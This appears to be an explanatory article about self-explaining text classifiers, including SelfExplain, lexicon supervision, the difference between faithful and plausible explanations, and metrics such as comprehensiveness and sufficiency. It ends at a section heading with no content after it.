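# Self-explaining text classifiers and lexicon supervision

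## Text classifiers, their explanations, and the difference between faithful and plausible

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels. Moderation teams use classifiers to label posts as toxic or not toxic. Other common uses are separating positive film reviews from negative ones and sorting questions by type. A *self-explaining* text classifier also outputs the words, phrases or concepts that it presents as the reasons for its label. *Lexicon supervision* trains such a model to favour reasons from a list of words chosen for the task, such as known insults for toxicity or words of praise and complaint for reviews.

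A modern classifier computes its label from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from them why it made a decision. Both ideas respond to this problem. A few highlighted words next to the label would let a moderator check the decision or a developer notice that the model relies on the wrong thing. But this only works if the highlighted words are the ones that led to the prediction. An explanation can look right and have little to do with the prediction, and much of the dispute about these methods is over how often that happens and how anyone could tell. Two systems provide concrete cases. *SelfExplain* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) introduced a classifier that scores the phrases of its own input, and *LEXPLAIN* (Ahia, Gonen and colleagues, 2023) added a word list to that classifier's training.

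### How a classifier reaches a label

To classify a sentence such as "she is the biggest idiot on the planet", which comes from the toxicity data that Ahia and colleagues use, a text classifier first uses a tokenizer to split it into tokens, which are whole words or, for rarer words, pieces of words. An encoder, which is a pretrained network, then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that also reflects the token's context. Most classifiers of this kind follow BERT, an encoder from Google that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). Its smaller version has 110 million weights and gives every token a vector of 768 numbers. BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words of unlabeled text from books and English Wikipedia, mainly by guessing hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Because each vector reflects context, the vector for "planet" in the example may also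 carry information about "idiot" or any other word in the sentence, which matters a good deal for explanations.

BERT puts a special token in front of every input, and the vector at that position serves as a summary of the whole text. To turn the encoder into a classifier, a developer adds one small layer. It multiplies the summary vector h by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant b for each label, and so produces one raw score z per label:

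z = Wh + b

The softmax function then converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If "toxic" has a raw score of 2.2 and "not toxic" a raw score of 0, the probability of "toxic" is 9.03 / (9.03 + 1), or 0.90. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability.

Training on labelled examples lowers the cross-entropy loss. For a single text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.90 and 2.30 when it is 0.10, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. Each training step slightly adjusts all the weights, including those of the encoder. With two labels, W adds only 1,536 new weights to BERT's 110 million. Nearly all the computation that decides the label therefore happens inside the encoder, where no single number has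 an obvious meaning.

The design is old for the field, but people still use it every day. For sorting texts into fixed labels, *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found fine-tuned encoders (pretrained encoders with further training on the task) at least as accurate as prompted large language models, at a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) applied a BERT variant to 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A case can allege several violations at once, so their version of the design gives each of the ten treaty articles its own yes-or-no probability, with no softmax across them. They also gave rarely alleged articles more weight in the loss and tuned a separate decision threshold for each article.

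### Relevance scores, rationales, and where they come from

An explanation is whatever a model or method presents as the reasons for a prediction. It usually consists of either relevance scores or a rationale. A relevance score is a number for how much a word, phrase or concept contributed to the predicted label, while a rationale is a subset of the input words. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) represents relevance scores as a vector with one real number per input feature, and a rationale as a set of features. For the example sentence, the scores might be 0.6 for "idiot", 0.2 for "biggest" and close to zero for the other words, while the rationale would be "the biggest idiot".

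The most common way to turn scores into a rationale is to keep the k highest-scoring words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the supporting words or sentences, sets k for each dataset to the average length of the human markings. Another option is to keep the k consecutive words with the highest total score.

There is also the matter of where an explanation comes from. A post-hoc explanation is the work of a separate method on a finished model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts the methods that score single words into several families:

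- Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace a word and record how far the output moves.
- Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's vector.
- Local surrogate methods such as LIME run the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fit a simple, readable model to the results.
- Shapley methods average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words.
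- Attention weights are already inside the encoder, where they set how much each token's vector draws on every other token. People have often read them as relevance scores.

That last habit is risky because an attention weight at the position of "planet" applies to a vector that already blends in other words, as Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). The weight measures the importance of some unknown interaction among all the tokens, whereas colouring in "planet" on a heat-map suggests something much more definite.

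A built-in explanation comes from the classifier itself. For Rajagopal and colleagues, this means a model that learns to explain and classify together, under one training objective. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, counting a method as intrinsic only if its interpretable part lies on the path of computation to the output, so that changing this part changes the output. A classifier could produce a label and an explanation in the same pass and still fail that condition, for instance if a side branch computed the explanation and the label didn't depend on it. The term "self-explaining classifier" covers models that meet the condition and models that don't, since it requires only that the architecture output an explanation along with the label.

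Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a model's built-in explanations should not be assumed to be faithful. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must be tested, and hold these explanations to the same tests as post-hoc ones. Their cautionary example is attention, which researchers had treated as inherently interpretable until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on it.

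### Word lists and marked texts

A lexicon is a list of words for a task, sometimes with a strength for each word. A sentiment lexicon might mark "abase" as strongly negative and "abandon" as weakly negative. The same list applies to every text in every dataset for that task.

To produce a human rationale, by contrast, people read a particular text, choose a label for it, and mark the words that justify the label. HateXplain contains rationales of this kind for posts from a collection of about 20,000 taken from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labeled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech and marked the words behind their choice, which took some 60,000 readings in total. Ahia and colleagues give this expense as the reason to try a lexicon instead. They call a lexicon "type-level" supervision, meaning that it applies to a word as a vocabulary item, regardless of its individual occurrences.

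The saving has a drawback. One film review in their data calls the film a "lackluster, unessential sequel to the classic disney adaptation". A person explaining the negative label would mark "lackluster" and "unessential". A lexicon that lists "classic" as positive will also flag that word, although here it is praise for another film.

Marked texts are also an imperfect standard, because people disagree about which words matter. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement of 0.49 among HateXplain's annotators on the marked words, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Their agreement on the labels was lower, at 0.42. Two experts who marked 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians reached 0.62 on the words. The literature usually combines annotators' marks into a single "human rationale" by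 taking a majority vote on each word.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is the usual reference for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it reflects what drives the model's prediction. Earlier work often did not distinguish the two, or measured one and reported it as the other.

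Their example of an explanation that is plausible but not necessarily faithful comes from a text generator added to a classifier and trained on explanations that people wrote. Given the example sentence and the label "toxic", the generator would probably write that the post insults a woman by calling her an idiot. Any reader would accept that, but the generator learned what people write about insults, and it would produce the same sentence even if the classifier had reacted to something else.

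An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. In common toxicity datasets, the toxic label correlates with African American English, and a classifier can learn this correlation during training. Suppose such a classifier flags a friendly post because of the word "finna" (roughly, "about to"). Most readers would find an explanation that highlights only "finna" absurd, but it would be correct, and far more useful than a sensible-looking one because it exposes the fault. Jain and colleagues likewise write that without faithful explanations nobody can know whether a model is exploiting a sensitive feature such as gender.

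So an odd-looking explanation is ambiguous. For the "biggest idiot" sentence, SelfExplain's top phrase was a fragment about the planet. Ahia and colleagues present this as a failure, with "the biggest idiot" as the better answer. The planet fragment is plainly a worse account of why a person would call the sentence toxic, but comparing the two phrases cannot show whether it is a worse account of why that classifier did.

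Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out scoring explanations against human-provided answers, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes, and an explanation of a mistake should include whatever caused it.

How much faithfulness matters depends on who is reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes gives the model's real reasons. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in this situation. Shanklin and colleagues point to existing US law, which requires a lender that turns down an applicant to state the principal reasons. If a model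 made the decision, the stated reasons have to be the model's.

Usefulness is a third quality, which can diverge from faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented heat-map system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions with them, even though every map is, by design, false about the model.

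Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is far smaller than the computation it describes and has to leave something out, so one can always find an input where the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

### Measuring faithfulness by deletion

The common measures rest on a simple idea. If certain words drove the prediction, then taking them away should weaken it, and keeping only those words should preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues turned this into two numbers. Write p(text) for the probability that the classifier gives to the label it originally predicted, and keep that label fixed throughout. Then:

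comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the explanation)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(explanation alone)

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. Despite its name, sufficiency measures how much is lost when the classifier is given only the explanation.

Suppose the classifier gives the full example sentence a probability of 0.90 for "toxic", and the explanation is "the biggest idiot". Without those three words, the remaining text ("she is on the planet") gets 0.35. The three words alone get 0.84. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. Both scores are good because the probability drops sharply when the explanation is removed and only slightly when everything else is removed.

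An explanation can score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a post contains two separate insults and the explanation names only one. That insult alone may be enough for "toxic", which gives a low and therefore good sufficiency. But when it is deleted, the other insult keeps the probability high, so comprehensiveness is also low, which is a poor score because the explanation leaves out half the evidence.

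Either measure can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident when the explanation was removed from the text. Negative sufficiency, which is not rare, means that it was more confident on the explanation alone than on the full text. Published scores are averages over a test set. Across the ten configurations that Muscato and colleagues tabulate for HateXplain, comprehensiveness ranges from 0.26 to 0.48 and sufficiency from −0.03 to 0.29.

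Deleting tokens according to their relevance scores requires a cut-off. To avoid depending on a single cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues also take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and average the results.

### The retrained-classifier test

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test the trained classifier without changing its weights. The retrained-classifier test uses the accuracy of a new classifier, trained only on the explanations, as a sign of whether they are enough to predict the label.

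The procedure comes from FRESH, a pipeline that Jain and colleagues designed for a somewhat different purpose. They first train a model on full texts and use it only to score words. Next they cut each text down to its top-scoring words or its top-scoring run of words. Finally they train a second, independent classifier that receives only these extracts. Because this classifier can use only the extracted words, the extract is a faithful rationale for its predictions. This guarantee does not cover the first model, whose word scores need not reflect how it makes its own predictions.

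Later researchers used the last step to test explanations from other systems. They collect the top-ranked phrases for every text, train a fresh BERT classifier on those phrases, and compare its accuracy with that of classifiers trained on competing explanations or on the full text. Rajagopal and colleagues applied this test to sentiment classification. Ahia and colleagues instead required the new classifier to reproduce the original classifier's predictions, right or wrong, so their test measures more directly how well the explanations reflect the model's behavior.

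### Measuring agreement with people

Overlap scores compare an explanation with a human rationale, so they measure plausibility. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, computed over words. Precision is the share of the explanation's words that people also marked, and recall is the share of the human-marked words that the explanation contains. If people marked "biggest idiot" and the explanation is "the biggest idiot", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80.

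Intersection over union divides the number of words the two spans share by the number of words that appear in either, which gives 2/3 here. DeYoung and colleagues count a span as a match when this ratio exceeds 0.5, and compute an F1 score from the matches. A span can therefore match despite a stray "the", but "idiot" alone has a ratio of exactly 0.5 and does not count.

When relevance scores have no cut-off, researchers usually measure the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve covers cut-offs from strict to lenient, and the area under it is larger when a method ranks the human-marked words above the rest.

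The ERASER results put the two kinds of measure next to each other. For film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier and scored its words in four ways, one of them random:

| Scoring method | Agreement with people (area under curve) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
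| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with the human markings. LIME agreed with them hardly better than chance, but deleting the words it selected hurt the prediction most. Attention led on agreement and another method led on comprehensiveness in five of the benchmark's seven datasets. LIME led on both in the other two, a fact-checking dataset and a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

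## The case for building explanations into the classifier

Supporters of self-explaining classifiers object to the usual practice of training a classifier to predict labels and trying to explain it only afterwards. The training loss depends only on the labels, so it doesn't push the model to compute in pieces that a person could read, yet a post-hoc method has to assume that such pieces exist. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, attribute the problem to classifiers "that were never designed to be explainable". The proposed solution is to train the prediction and the explanation together.

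### What an explanation made afterwards can miss

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the classic statement of this argument. Rudin describes post-hoc explanation as building a second, simpler model to imitate one that is too complicated to follow. The imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original on 90 per cent of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a reader can't tell which ones.

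Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both correlate with race in her data, so a simple second model that does use race could reproduce most of the predictions. An explanation based on the second model would wrongly give race as the reason for the first model's predictions. She also shows two nearly identical heat-maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Demonstrations usually include only the map for the correct label, which hides this similarity.

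Rudin's remedy goes further than anything in this literature on text. She wants models simple enough to follow as a whole, such as a list of three rules about age and past crimes that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. She argues that such simplicity need not reduce accuracy, though her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful features, not raw text. Self-explaining text classifiers usually keep the whole encoder and add structure to it or around it. They accept her diagnosis, but most of their computation stays as hard to follow as before, so her guarantee does not automatically apply to them.

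*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, June 2026) makes a version of this argument that is more specific about what goes wrong with post-hoc explanations. Perturbation methods feed the model texts with words blanked out. If training never included such texts, the change in the output may only show how the model handles strange input. Gradient methods measure the response to a tiny change in a word's vector, but the reader of an explanation usually wants to know what would happen without the word. Both methods would work on a model trained to behave well under them, but ordinary training doesn't do this. Gao and colleagues call the resulting mismatch between explanation and computation the "fidelity gap". They add that post-hoc methods can narrow the gap by intervening directly on a model's internal parts, but the findings are then so fine-grained that they are hard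 to assemble into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tried to keep what makes a linear model readable while leaving the difficult part to a neural network. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

f(x) = θ_1 x_1 + … + θ_n x_n + θ_0

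People can read a linear model because each input means something, each coefficient shows the direction and size of an effect, and the effects add. But fixed coefficients are too rigid for most problems. For example, a fixed coefficient for "cold" can't count against a soup and in favour of a beer.

So Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let the coefficients depend on the input, with a neural network computing a new set for every case. They also replace the raw inputs with a small number of concepts, because a single pixel (or a single number in a word's vector) means nothing to a person. The prediction becomes

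f(x) = Σ_i θ_i(x) h_i(x)

where h_i(x) is the degree to which concept i is present and θ_i(x) is its relevance for this particular input. The explanation is the list of these pairs. Their definition allows other ways of combining the contributions θ_i(x)h_i(x), provided that each one enters separately and that raising it never lowers the output.

Suppose a classifier labels a film review "positive" when its total score is above zero. In one review, praise for the acting is present to degree 0.9 and has a coefficient of 1.5, so it contributes 1.35. Complaints about the plot are present to degree 0.8 and have a coefficient of −2.0, so they contribute −1.60. The total is −0.25, which is slightly negative because the complaints outweigh the praise. These two contributions make up the whole sum, so they fully explain this last step.

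That completeness is worth little if the coefficients can jump about. A sufficiently flexible network could give complaints about the plot a coefficient of −2.0 in one review and +2.0 in an almost identical one. The arithmetic would still be right, but nobody would learn from it how the model treats complaints about plots. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a stability penalty to the loss:

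L_θ = ‖∇_x f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x)‖

The first term, ∇_x f(x), is the output's actual response to small changes in the input. J_h(x) is a table of how much each concept changes with each part of the input, so θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x) is the response one would expect if the coefficients stayed fixed. The penalty is the distance between the two. When it is near zero, the model behaves like an ordinary linear model near x, and each coefficient can be read as the change in output per unit change in its concept. Training minimises the classification loss plus λ times this penalty, and a larger λ makes the coefficients more stable.

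Experts can supply the concepts. When no expert list exists, the network learns its own concepts and is trained to preserve enough information to reconstruct the input while using only a few concepts at a time. People then interpret a learned concept by looking at the training examples that activate it most.

In the experiments the network lost little accuracy. On handwritten digits it reached 99.11 per cent without the stability penalty and 98.7 per cent at the highest setting tried. On the COMPAS data it reached 82.02 per cent, against 78.54 for a plain logistic model. The post-hoc methods were unstable. Faint noise added to an image of a digit changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.0001 but visibly rearranged their heat-maps. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also searched around each input for the small change that most altered the explanation, and their network's explanations were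 consistently the most stable. That comparison somewhat favours their network, since its training penalises roughly the property that the test measures.

The explanation likewise passes their faithfulness test automatically, because the test removes a concept by setting its coefficient to zero, and in a sum this changes the output by exactly the concept's contribution. This is an advantage of the design, but it covers only the step from concepts to label. The concepts and coefficients still come from neural networks that nobody can interpret. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) later exploited this by constructing inputs that changed the learned concepts, and with them the explanation, without changing the output.

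All of these tests used images and tables. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola named language as a natural next step.

### How SelfExplain scores phrases

Rajagopal and colleagues took that step with SelfExplain, using phrases as the concepts. They chose phrases because a word's meaning can depend on the words around it. In "nervous breakdowns are not entertaining", a high score for "entertaining" alone would puzzle a reader, whereas "are not entertaining" makes sense as a reason for a negative label.

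A parser first breaks the sentence into a tree of nested phrases. "The plot falls flat" contains "the plot", "falls flat" and, inside the latter, "flat". The encoder then reads the whole sentence once, and the vector for a phrase, u_j, is the average of its words' vectors. The vector for the whole sentence, u_S, is that of the summary token. The label comes from u_S in nearly the ordinary way:

l_Y = softmax(W_y g(u_S) + b_y)

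Here g is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and l_Y is the list of label probabilities.

The part that scores the phrases is the *local interpretability layer*. It subtracts the sentence vector from the phrase vector and turns the difference into a second set of label probabilities, using weights of its own:

t_j = g(u_j) − g(u_S)

s_j = softmax(W_v t_j + b_v)

Rajagopal and colleagues interpret s_j as the label distribution without the contribution of phrase j. The relevance score of the phrase is the difference between the two probabilities for the predicted label c:

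r_j = l_Y(c) − s_j(c)

A high r_j is supposed to mean that the predicted label would lose much of its probability if the phrase did not contribute.

The calculation is easy to follow with small numbers. Everything in this example is invented, including the two-number vectors (a real encoder of this kind uses hundreds of numbers). Suppose the main classifier gives "the plot falls flat" a probability of 0.90 for "negative", and the sentence vector is (1.0, 1.0). The word vectors for "falls" and "flat" are (0.8, 1.0) and (0.2, 1.6), so the vector for "falls flat" is their average, (0.5, 1.3). Subtracting the sentence vector gives t = (−0.5, 0.3). Let the local layer's weights for "negative" be (1, −2), with weights of zero for "positive" and no added constants. The raw score for "negative" is then −0.5 − 0.6 = −1.1, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.25. The relevance score is 0.90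 − 0.25 = 0.65. The other phrases work the same way:

| Phrase | Phrase vector | t_j | Raw score for "negative" | s_j("negative") | r_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the plot | (1.4, 0.3) | (0.4, −0.7) | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| falls flat | (0.5, 1.3) | (−0.5, 0.3) | −1.1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| flat | (0.2, 1.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.78 |

SelfExplain would list "flat" first and "falls flat" second.

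The three scores add up to 1.47, although the classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.90, because phrases overlap and each is scored separately. In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's model, by contrast, the contributions sum to the output. The "without" in the definition of s_j is also an interpretation, because SelfExplain never deletes the phrase and rereads the sentence, and u_S comes from an encoder that has seen every word. Whether r_j is tied to the prediction at all depends on what training does to the local layer.

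### Phrases from the training data, and the three-part loss

The second addition, the *global interpretability layer*, draws on phrases from the training set. Before training, Rajagopal and colleagues collect all of these phrases and represent each by the average of its words' embeddings (the vectors that enter the encoder, before it adds context). For a new sentence, the layer retrieves the K phrases whose vectors are closest in direction to the sentence vector, with K set to 5 or 10. Training changes the vectors, so the program rebuilds the phrase index at regular intervals.

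They call the retrieved phrases the most "influential" concepts in the training data. In the ordinary sense, a training phrase influenced a prediction if the prediction would have been different without it. The layer measures similarity instead. Guide Labs, whose model has a comparable retrieval feature, claims only similarity, reasoning that a claim about influence would require estimating the effect of retraining on different data.

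Training ties the parts together with a loss of three terms:

L = L_Y + αL_G + βL_L

L_Y is the usual cross-entropy loss for the main classifier. L_G is the cross-entropy loss on the label that the global layer predicts from a weighted sum of its retrieved phrases. L_L is the same loss on the label that the local layer predicts from a weighted sum of the s_j for all phrases. Both α and β were 0.1 in the reported models. All three terms use the correct label of the text, so SelfExplain can train on any ordinary labelled dataset without anyone having to mark reasons.

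SelfExplain's two extra terms only require each layer to predict the label. Rajagopal and colleagues present them as regularization in the tradition of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but the 2018 penalty constrains how relevance scores behave when the input changes. Requiring the local layer to predict the label is odd, because the distributions that should show what is lost without each phrase must also predict the right label when combined.

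In an example from the paper's analysis, the top local phrases for "it's a very charming and often affecting journey" are "often affecting" and "very charming". When the sentence is changed to "it's a charming and often affecting journey of people", the top local phrase becomes "of people", but the phrases retrieved from the training data stay the same.

### Accuracy with the extra layers

Rajagopal and colleagues added the two layers to XLNet and RoBERTa, two successors to BERT, and compared each with the same encoder without them. The tasks were the sentiment of sentences from film reviews with two grades (SST-2) or five (SST-5), questions sorted into 6 or 50 types (TREC), and subjective versus objective sentences (SUBJ). The figures are accuracies in per cent, with K = 5:

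| Task | XLNet alone | XLNet with SelfExplain | RoBERTa alone | RoBERTa with SelfExplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| SST-5 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.5 | 54.3 |
| TREC-6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| TREC-50 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| SUBJ | 96.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 96.3 |

Nine of the ten comparisons favour SelfExplain, most by small margins. The TREC-6 test set has 500 questions, so RoBERTa's gain there is three questions and XLNet's loss is one. The SST-2 figures come from the development set, and the table shows the best of several settings for α and β but omits the spread over repeated runs. I would not read much into the gains, but the table does support the more modest claim that the explanation layers did not hurt accuracy.

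The local and global layers also added little overhead. With K = 5, training slowed from 2.74 to 2.50 steps per second and needed 3 per cent more memory. The local layer alone raised XLNet's SST-2 accuracy to 94.3, and the global layer alone raised it to 94.0, but neither alone changed RoBERTa's.

### Do the phrases carry the label?

In the retrained-classifier test on the sentiment data, Rajagopal and colleagues limited each explanation to 20 per cent of the input's length, or three to four words for an average sentence of under 20 words. The new classifier reached an accuracy of 0.84 on the local phrases and 0.93 on the phrases retrieved from the training set. Attention, the best competing method, scored 0.81, and gradient scores reached at most 0.70. A classifier trained on the full text scored 0.90, lower than the one trained on retrieved phrases, so this result reflects the test as much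 as the explanations.

The competing scores match, to two decimal places, those Jain and colleagues published a year earlier. Theirs are averages of macro F1 (F1 computed for each label and then averaged), while the SelfExplain figures are accuracies. This probably matters little, because the two measures are usually close on a two-label task with similar numbers of positive and negative sentences. In the earlier paper, attention scored between 0.80 and 0.82 over repeated runs. The local layer's 0.84 is just outside that range, but it is a single figure. The local phrases therefore seem to predict the label somewhat better than attention does, though a few more runs could shrink or widen the margin.

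In a more direct experiment, Rajagopal and colleagues removed the top local phrase from 50 randomly chosen SST-2 sentences. On the shortened sentences, the XLNet version's accuracy fell by about 14 per cent and human labellers' accuracy fell by 7 per cent. They conclude that the local layer finds relevant phrases, and the result is some evidence for this. Of their experiments, this one comes closest to testing faithfulness, because it changes the input and measures the effect on the classifier itself.

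But 14 per cent of 50 sentences is only seven, and there was no comparison with removing a random phrase. Some deletions also removed most of the sentence. "Holden caulfield did it better" became "holden caulfield", and the prediction flipped from negative to positive. Only a name was left, so the classifier had little information to use, whichever phrase had driven the original prediction.

Rajagopal and colleagues also checked whether the layers agree about the label. On SST-2, the labels predicted by the local layer matched those of the main classifier with an F1 score of 96.6 per cent, and those predicted by the global layer matched completely. They take this as validation that the explanations lead to the same predictions. High agreement is to be expected, however, because the loss trains all three layers on the same labels. Even two unrelated classifiers that were each right on 94.6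 per cent of a two-label task would agree about 90 per cent of the time. The agreement also concerns only the label that the local layer predicts from all the phrases together, so the ranking of phrases that users see could be quite wrong without lowering it.

### What people made of the explanations

Fourteen graduate students in computer science compared SelfExplain's explanations for 50 SST-2 sentences with those from a gradient heat-map and from influence functions, a post-hoc method that picks out training examples. They could see the correct and predicted labels. SelfExplain gained 32 per cent on whether the explanation adequately justified the prediction, and 29 per cent over the best alternative on which explanation was easier to understand. It also had the highest average trust score, on a scale from 1 to 5.

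These are fairly encouraging as measures of plausibility. A short phrase is easier to read than a sentence with scattered words coloured in. But, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, such judgements cannot show that an explanation is faithful.

A smaller study tested more directly whether explanations help people predict the model's behaviour. Three judges tried to guess the model's prediction for 16 sentences, with and without the explanation. The sentences were split equally among true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. With the explanation, the judges improved by an average of 22 per cent. If that means percentage points, they made about eleven more correct guesses out of 48.

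The test is harder than it looks because the model was wrong on half of the chosen sentences, so a judge who just read each sentence correctly would score 50 per cent. To do better, the judges needed some hint of when the model had gone wrong, and the explanations apparently gave one. It is less clear whether the explanations also showed why the model chose each label. If a phrase such as "spiteful idiots" appears next to a review, anyone can guess that the model chose "negative", whether or not the phrase affected the decision.

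The published examples vary in quality. For "too slow, too long and too little happens", the local phrases are "too long", "too little happens" and "too little", which are clearly reasonable. For a review that calls a film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but heart-warming, the model predicts "positive", yet its top local phrases include "corny" and "schmaltzy". The phrases retrieved from the training set are sometimes stranger. For the two-word review "very bad", SelfExplain shows "held my interest" and "intriguing, observant". Odd explanations like these, and like the planet fragment in the toxicity example, are not necessarily unfaithful, but it is hard to say what a moderator or developer should do with them.

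### Later attempts

Later work also trains a label and an explanation under one objective, but uses language models that write out their reasons. *CLSGen* (2026) combines two losses, one for generating a written explanation followed by the label, and one for a separate classification layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Both losses adjust the shared weights. The method resembles SelfExplain, but its explanations are sentences instead of phrases, and people or another source must supply example explanations for training.

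Guide Labs addresses the worry that built-in explanations will hold back larger models. Its Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, passes its final representation through a layer of named concepts (plus an unnamed remainder) before producing each output word. That layer takes up 4 per cent of the weights. In training runs spanning a thousandfold range of computing effort, it reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. The finished model scored within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These results give some support, well beyond tables and rule lists, to Rudin's claim that a readable model need not be much less accurate, but Steerling-8B generates text, so they do not carry over directly to classifiers.

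For classifiers, the most useful recent evidence comes from Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*. They return to the additive form of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola and build it into the encoder itself. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by weights w and adds a constant. Wang and colleagues remove every such constant and replace the multiplication with

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

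where ŵ is w rescaled to length 1 and cos(x, ŵ) is 1 when input and weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With B above 1 (they mostly use 1.5), a poor match shrinks the output. Weights can then only produce a strong signal by lining up with patterns in the input, which should keep irrelevant words from showing up in the explanation. And because no constants remain, the whole network amounts, for any given text, to one set of weights multiplied by the token vectors. Each token gets a share of the raw score, and the shares add up to the total.

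They converted BERT in this way and tested it on news topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDB) and hate speech (HateXplain). The built-in explanations beat the best post-hoc explanations of an ordinary BERT on comprehensiveness by an average of 14.63 points, where 100 points is a probability of 1. They also ran most of the post-hoc methods on the converted model, which makes it possible to see where the improvement comes from:

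| Explanation with the best comprehensiveness | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, ordinary BERT | 52.16 | 58.29 | 44.86 |
| Post-hoc, converted BERT | 57.99 | 70.05 | 44.93 |
| Built-in, converted BERT | 64.22 | 75.33 | 59.66 |

On film reviews, about two thirds of the gain was already there when LIME explained the converted model, compared with about half on news topics and almost none on hate speech. Scores for different models are not strictly comparable, since one model may be more sensitive to missing words. Still, the pattern fits rather well with the original argument that part of the trouble with post-hoc explanation lies in the models, and that a model built for explanation can be easier to explain with other methods too. Shapley sampling was an exception, as its comprehensiveness was lower on the converted model for all three datasets and fell from 43.96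 to 15.90 on news topics. The built-in explanations were also much faster, taking 0.08 seconds per 100 film reviews against 6.82 for LIME on the ordinary model.

Five annotators rated explanations for 50 texts and preferred the built-in ones to three post-hoc alternatives. Wang and colleagues did not compare their model with other self-explaining classifiers. They say this is partly because such classifiers often improve only marginally on post-hoc methods.

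Conversion reduced accuracy by about one point on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.21 points on film reviews. The converted model also relied more on suspicious words. Of the HateXplain test posts containing the word "black", 49 per cent are labelled toxic. An ordinary BERT classified 53 per cent of these posts as toxic and the converted model 57 per cent, while a version with B raised to 2.5 classified 74 per cent as toxic. Wang and colleagues reply that the clearer explanations make this kind of bias easier to find.

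## The case for guiding explanations with word lists

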